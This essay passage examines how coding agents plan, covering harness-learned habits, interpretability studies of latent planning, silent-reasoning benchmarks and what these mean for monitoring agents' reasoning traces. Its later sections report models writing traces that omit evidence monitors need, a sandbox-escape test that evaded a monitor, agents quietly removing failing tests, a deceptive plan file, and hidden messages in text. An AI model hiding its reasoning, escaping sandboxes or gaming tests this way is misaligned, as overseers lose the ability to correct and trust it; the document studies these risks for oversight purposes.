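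Training used sequences of only 32,000 tokens, so the agent may have learned the habit because of that limit and kept it after the limit was gone.

Li and colleagues also compared compaction with a longer window. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air with a 160,000-token window and no summaries, and another to compact in a window half that size. The first solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the second solved 66.4%. When the second copy had to work in the long window without compaction, its score dropped to 61.8%, so its training helped mostly in the conditions it had trained in.

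Neither result covers the stronger models and million-token context windows that Anthropic had when it withdrew the todo tools. The results suggest that such models would still benefit from summaries when money or time is short, but would have less need for a list that only repeats what is already in the context.

### Habits learned from one harness

A company that trains a model in its own harness may teach it that harness's conventions along with better planning, so that the model writes files because doing so worked there. In *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor says its main lesson was to match training closely to the eventual use, which included work on the harness. OpenAI likewise trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in Codex's terminal program.

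Kellogg suspected something like this as soon as Cognition published its findings about Sonnet 4.5. The model used files to communicate with subagents and summarised before the harness cleared its context, which is how Claude Code works. He guessed from this behaviour that Anthropic had "trained claude code into sonnet".

The best evidence comes from a file-editing tool, not a planning tool. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, investigated why newer Claude models made mistakes when they edited files in Pi, another coding harness. Pi's tool takes a list of edits, each with the old text and the new text. When Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 failed, they usually supplied both texts correctly but added fields the tool doesn't have, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, so Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models never did this, but Opus 4.8 did it about 20% of the time in one user's session.

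Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler format with one optional extra field, which might be why the models expect another field in Pi's. Claude Code also repairs many faulty calls and quietly discards unknown fields. If training works the same way, a slightly wrong call still leads to a finished task and a full reward, so nothing discourages it. The errors disappeared when he switched on a setting that forces the model to follow the format exactly. The Codex models he tested didn't have the problem.

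The same process could shape how models write notes. If the training harness keeps a project folder between sessions and loads certain files at the start, runs that use those files will succeed more often. The model learns that information in files survives between sessions, and may keep writing them in a harness that never loads them. If the harness also shows the model a todo list at regular intervals, the model could come to depend on those reminders. Ronacher studied only the edit tool, so this extends his argument.

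The notes that people find in their project folders also depend on the harness's instructions at the time, so counting them doesn't isolate the effect of training. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, the harness prompted the model for a continuation file at every context replacement. Cursor's harness prompts Composer for a summary. Claude Code's instructions used to forbid planning documents unless the user asked for one.

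A fairer test would compare one model before and after its long-horizon training. Both versions would do the migration in a harness that neither has used, with no mention of notes, and the test would count the plans and notes each one writes. Developers are best placed to run this test because they have the earlier versions. Outsiders usually get only the finished model and a sentence or two about how it learned to work for so long.

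## How much do models plan without writing anything down?

An agent that can see its whole session has less need to write things down, so a strong model may keep some of its plans only in its activations. To check this, researchers need to define an internal plan strictly enough that a model can fail to meet the definition.

### A later word that shapes an earlier one

The sentence opening "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally continues with "an accountant". A model writes one token at a time, so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If its activations already represent "accountant", and it writes "an" for that reason, it has planned one word ahead.

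In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its representation of a planned word has two effects. It must cause the model to write that word later, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that make the planned word fit, which they call backward planning. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" might represent "Austin" straight away, and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whichever city is the capital, so the model hasn't done any backward planning.

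Suppose that while the agent in the migration writes the first helper file, its activations represent a decision to store dates as numbers. That decision is a plan in this sense if it changes how the agent writes the helper and leads it to use numbers for dates in later files.

Researchers use a probe to test whether such a representation exists. They have a model complete a thousand sentences, save its activations at one point in each, and train the probe to predict a word the model wrote later. If the probe also works on new sentences, information about the later word was present early. However, a probe could predict many of the tokens in a sequence like 0, 2, 4, 6 in advance, even though a model doesn't need to plan to write it. A network can also contain information that it never uses, so the probes that Huang and colleagues trained on planning puzzles didn't prove that their models used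 information about the answers.

To find out whether the representation affects the output, researchers delete, amplify or replace part of the activations while the model is writing, then compare the results. If the later word changes, and the words leading up to it change to fit it, the representation was part of a plan.

### Picking the rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence is a March 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues, which Hanna and Ameisen summarise. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a feature (a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept) represented "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. When they altered this feature, the model changed both the ending of the line and the words leading up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku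 therefore met both conditions, but its weights are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

Hanna and Ameisen (who also worked on the Anthropic study) looked for the same ability in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the "accountant" type of sentence, the two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, the models chose "an" less often. Multiplying those features by five in sentences the models had got wrong often fixed the error, even in the middle-sized models, which usually failed the task.

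The results on poems were weaker. The researchers collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed its second line about 60% of the time. They suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those from a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from each original and altered line and had the altered model finish them. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from either version, so the earlier words in the altered lines had not prepared for it. The models seem to write most of the second line without planning its ending, then use the first line near the end to find the sound they need. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model represented a specific word slightly early,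 such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in this model.

### When the probe succeeds and the intervention fails

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two kinds of test on larger open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. At the line break between the first and second lines, the probes could predict the second line's rhyme word, which came eight tokens later on average. The signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is, so the models appear to hold this information because the poem requires it.

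For the intervention, Ma and Rui gave a model two nearly identical prompts. One ended its first line with "a sudden sense of fright" and the other with "a sudden sense of fear". They then copied activations from the second run into the first. In one case, the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", a word that wasn't in its prompt. The table shows how often the model used the swapped rhyme for each place the researchers copied the activations.

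| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Probes found the same information there in the two larger models in the table, but those models did not use it and continued to rely on the rhyme word itself. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three models had planned.

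In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Swapping the signal through these five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, about 90% of the rate they got by replacing everything at the best single layer. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain. They also can't explain why a 27-billion-parameter Gemma shows the effect and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. They caution that a model may respond to information researchers insert at a given place even if it doesn't normally read that information there.

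Going back to the rhyme word is a sensible strategy when the word is still in the context. A coding agent can likewise go back to the user's request and the files it has already converted. Its behaviour may then look planned even if the network stores no plan, because it works out the same next step each time it reads the same text.

### Eight tokens and a whole migration

Other researchers have looked further ahead than a line of verse, or at other kinds of text. *ParaScopes* (2025) studies what a model's activations encode about text it has yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen describe related work that tries to recover the topic of a paragraph just before the model starts it. Recovering the topic shows only that the information is present. Some of it may be a by-product, since whatever helps a model predict the current token often helps with later ones too.

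In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained probes on a small model that had learned an artificial grammar of 32 symbols, but the probes gave no clear picture of how far ahead it planned. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies stories, and separates what probes can read about coming events in a model's activations from what changes when researchers alter those activations. The study closest to software is *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which Hanna and Ameisen describe as a search for planning circuits for code in Gemma-2. At 2 billion parameters, that model is far smaller than the ones that run commercial coding agents. The study's definition of planning also requires that the planned token influence the tokens before it.

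The clearest cases of internal planning therefore range from one word to about eight tokens, roughly a short line of code. The migration agent would write about 200,000 tokens of new code, which is about 25,000 times as long as the longest of these cases.

Models may plan further than a line ahead in ways these experiments can't detect. The experiments need a target that researchers can name in advance, such as a rhyme. A decision to store dates as numbers could show up in thousands of different tokens across 40 files, so there is no single planned token to look for. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backward from broader actions, such as making a certain suggestion, but report that little work has tried this. They also found that planning increased with model size, and the strongest models are much larger than those they tested.

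### Solving hard problems without showing work

Other researchers measure silent reasoning by testing how hard a problem a model can solve when it isn't allowed to write out any working.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published such measurements on 2 December 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people or other models oversee an agent are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

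凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a large change in mathematics. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student at most six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and the model itself may take seconds.

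An independent estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, covers 37 benchmarks instead of mathematics alone ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The researchers estimated how long humans take on tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. For Astra, the estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. For GPT-5.5, it was 3 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

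The new estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail every task in ten imaginary benchmarks. The researchers added these benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, because Astra scored 98% or more on 10 of the real ones, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of that length, in which case the true figure is higher. At 80% success instead of 50%, the horizon drops to about a minute and a half, and the imaginary benchmarks make little difference.

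The results for separate benchmarks are more useful for the question of planning, because Astra's abilities are so uneven.

| Test, with no written working | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic puzzle on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

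In the lookup test, each answer determines where to look next, and Astra handled chains of ten such steps perfectly. But it was poor at Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver normally has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back if they conflict. It was also tested on the Tower of London, a psychological test of planning in which the player rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a pattern. Astra solved half of the puzzles that take a person about 17 seconds, while in competition mathematics it solved half of the problems that take a person roughly 24 minutes. Part of the gap may reflect how much mathematics models see in training, but Astra's mathematics results are still a poor guide to how far ahead it can plan its own moves without writing.

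The researchers also found that appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the question raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12.4 points. The numbers had nothing to do with the problem, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute. Text can therefore help a model think without recording its thoughts. This might also be true of some todo lists, although these studies didn't test any.

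### Does the ability come from pretraining?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, suggests that these gains come from something other than reinforcement learning. If long tasks had taught models to plan internally, one would expect reinforcement learning to be the source. Wang and colleagues studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect a model's ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace and its ability to control what its trace contains, which they call controllability.

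In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of existing text. Researchers measure its skill by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives them 50% has a perplexity of 2. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining tend to be better at unwritten reasoning. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace.

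draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reports a strong correlation between perplexity before fine-tuning and unwritten reasoning afterwards. The post names a possible further cause for Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a network can send information through the same layers more than once before it produces a token, which would loosen the limit that makes long chains of steps pass through text. OpenAI disputes that this explains Astra's less revealing traces. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the company is confident that changes in architecture did not cause them.

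These findings are evidence against long-horizon training being the main source of unwritten reasoning. Better pretraining alone apparently lets a model do more without writing. But Wang and colleagues measured how well models answer without a reasoning trace, not how models organise work over hours. They also call both of their measures imperfect.

Hanna and Ameisen also hypothesize that reinforcement learning encourages internal planning, though they did not test this. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from the correct "an", so failing to plan does little harm. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own "a". Similarly, a migration agent that writes the first helper without considering the files that sort by date will have to deal with the consequences 20 files later.

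A model may also gain the ability to reason silently at one stage of training and the habit of doing so at another. Pretraining could make written steps unnecessary, and a reward that penalises long runs could then lead the model to leave them out. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses fewer reasoning tokens, which fits this explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates the effects of the two stages for that model.

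### Can an agent chain silent steps into a long plan?

Astra's 40 minutes of mathematics doesn't mean that it can keep track of a 40-minute plan for a coding task without writing it down. In the tests, the model answers a question and doesn't need to retain anything it worked out. The migration agent has to choose an order of work, follow it for hours, and still use the same date format at file 38.

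Errors would also add up, as they do in long written plans. If a model got each of ten dependent silent steps right 80% of the time, it would get all ten right only 11% of the time. Real agents do better because they run tests and read error messages between steps. That output is text, so an agent that relies on it is not planning entirely in its activations.

However, an agent might not need to carry a plan if it can silently work one out again from the session's text at each tool call, much as most of the models went back to the rhyme word. This seems the most plausible explanation for how a strong model gets through a long session without a todo list. It would work as long as the text makes clear what to do next. If two orders of work are equally good, the agent might start on one and switch to the other partway through.

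Readers of the estimate for Astra disagreed about what silent reasoning makes possible, and in particular about how a plan would carry over from one silent episode to the next. One commenter argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that an agent can repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning against competent monitoring, but called the trend very worrying.

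### What a plan reveals when the agent doesn't need it

A written plan is most informative when the agent can't do the work without it. A monitor can count on finding "remove failing tests" in a trace only if the agent has to write it. An agent that can plan the removal silently might write only "fix remaining test failures", which is true in a way but omits the part the user would object to. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) expect this protection, which depends on models needing to write, to weaken.

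Monitors do much better when they can read an agent's reasoning. In one benchmark in the Astra estimate, Astra judged whether another agent was committing sabotage. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of cases when it saw only the agent's actions and 99% when it also saw the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier study, also found that monitors did better with reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer traces were usually easier to monitor. Monitors would lose much of this advantage if traces shrank or left out the plan.

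Astra already often writes shorter traces that "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs" and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in The Stack. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the model's safety documentation, predicts that monitoring the trace will probably never be easier than it is now. The shorter traces are not necessarily deceptive, since an agent may leave out a step it found obvious, just as a person does, but a monitor loses the same information either way.

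AISI also tested whether models could leave certain content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this without being told to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

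In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, as Korbak and colleagues also argued in 2025.

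Todo lists and plan files are weaker evidence of a model's plans than traces are, because the model writes them for a reader. An agent that doesn't need one for its own work has little reason to include anything the reader wouldn't like. In an extreme case, a mesa-optimizer whose goal differs from the user's would write a plan file describing the migration the user wanted. A mismatch between plan and behaviour wouldn't reliably expose it, because ordinary agents also leave many of their plans unfinished. The user would do better to check results that would differ between an honest plan and a false one, such as the number of tests before and after the migration.

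### Plans that have to be stored

This worry is weaker for long jobs, because silent reasoning can't carry facts such as the old failure in the currency test from one session to the next. Agents on long jobs will therefore keep writing plans and notes that they actually use, and if a note leaves out something important, the next session will tend to fail.

An agent needs notes to carry facts about the task between sessions, but not goals that training has built into its weights. An agent inclined to delete failing tests will still be inclined to do so in a new session, without a note to remind it. Notes reveal more about schemes with several stages. If an agent makes a harmless-looking change in session 1 that it means to exploit in session 3, it would have to leave some record of the change or recognise its own work in the code.

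A model could also hide meaning in what it writes. The benchmarks for unwritten reasoning include several on steganography, which is concealing a message in ordinary text. Astra was about as good as GPT-5.5 at encoding and decoding such messages, so this skill did not improve along with its silent reasoning. Stored information may also be unreadable simply because it is encrypted. An agent that relies on the encrypted item in Codex's compaction may need to write less in a plan file that users can open.

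Developers could make notes more informative by making agents depend on them. If the harness gave each session only the project and a readable handoff, as Anthropic's November 2025 harness did, the next agent's success would depend on what the handoff contains. A user could then compare the handoff with the project and look closer at any success the handoff doesn't explain. However, each handoff would lose detail, which also lowered scores when Hu and colleagues added compaction to their harness.
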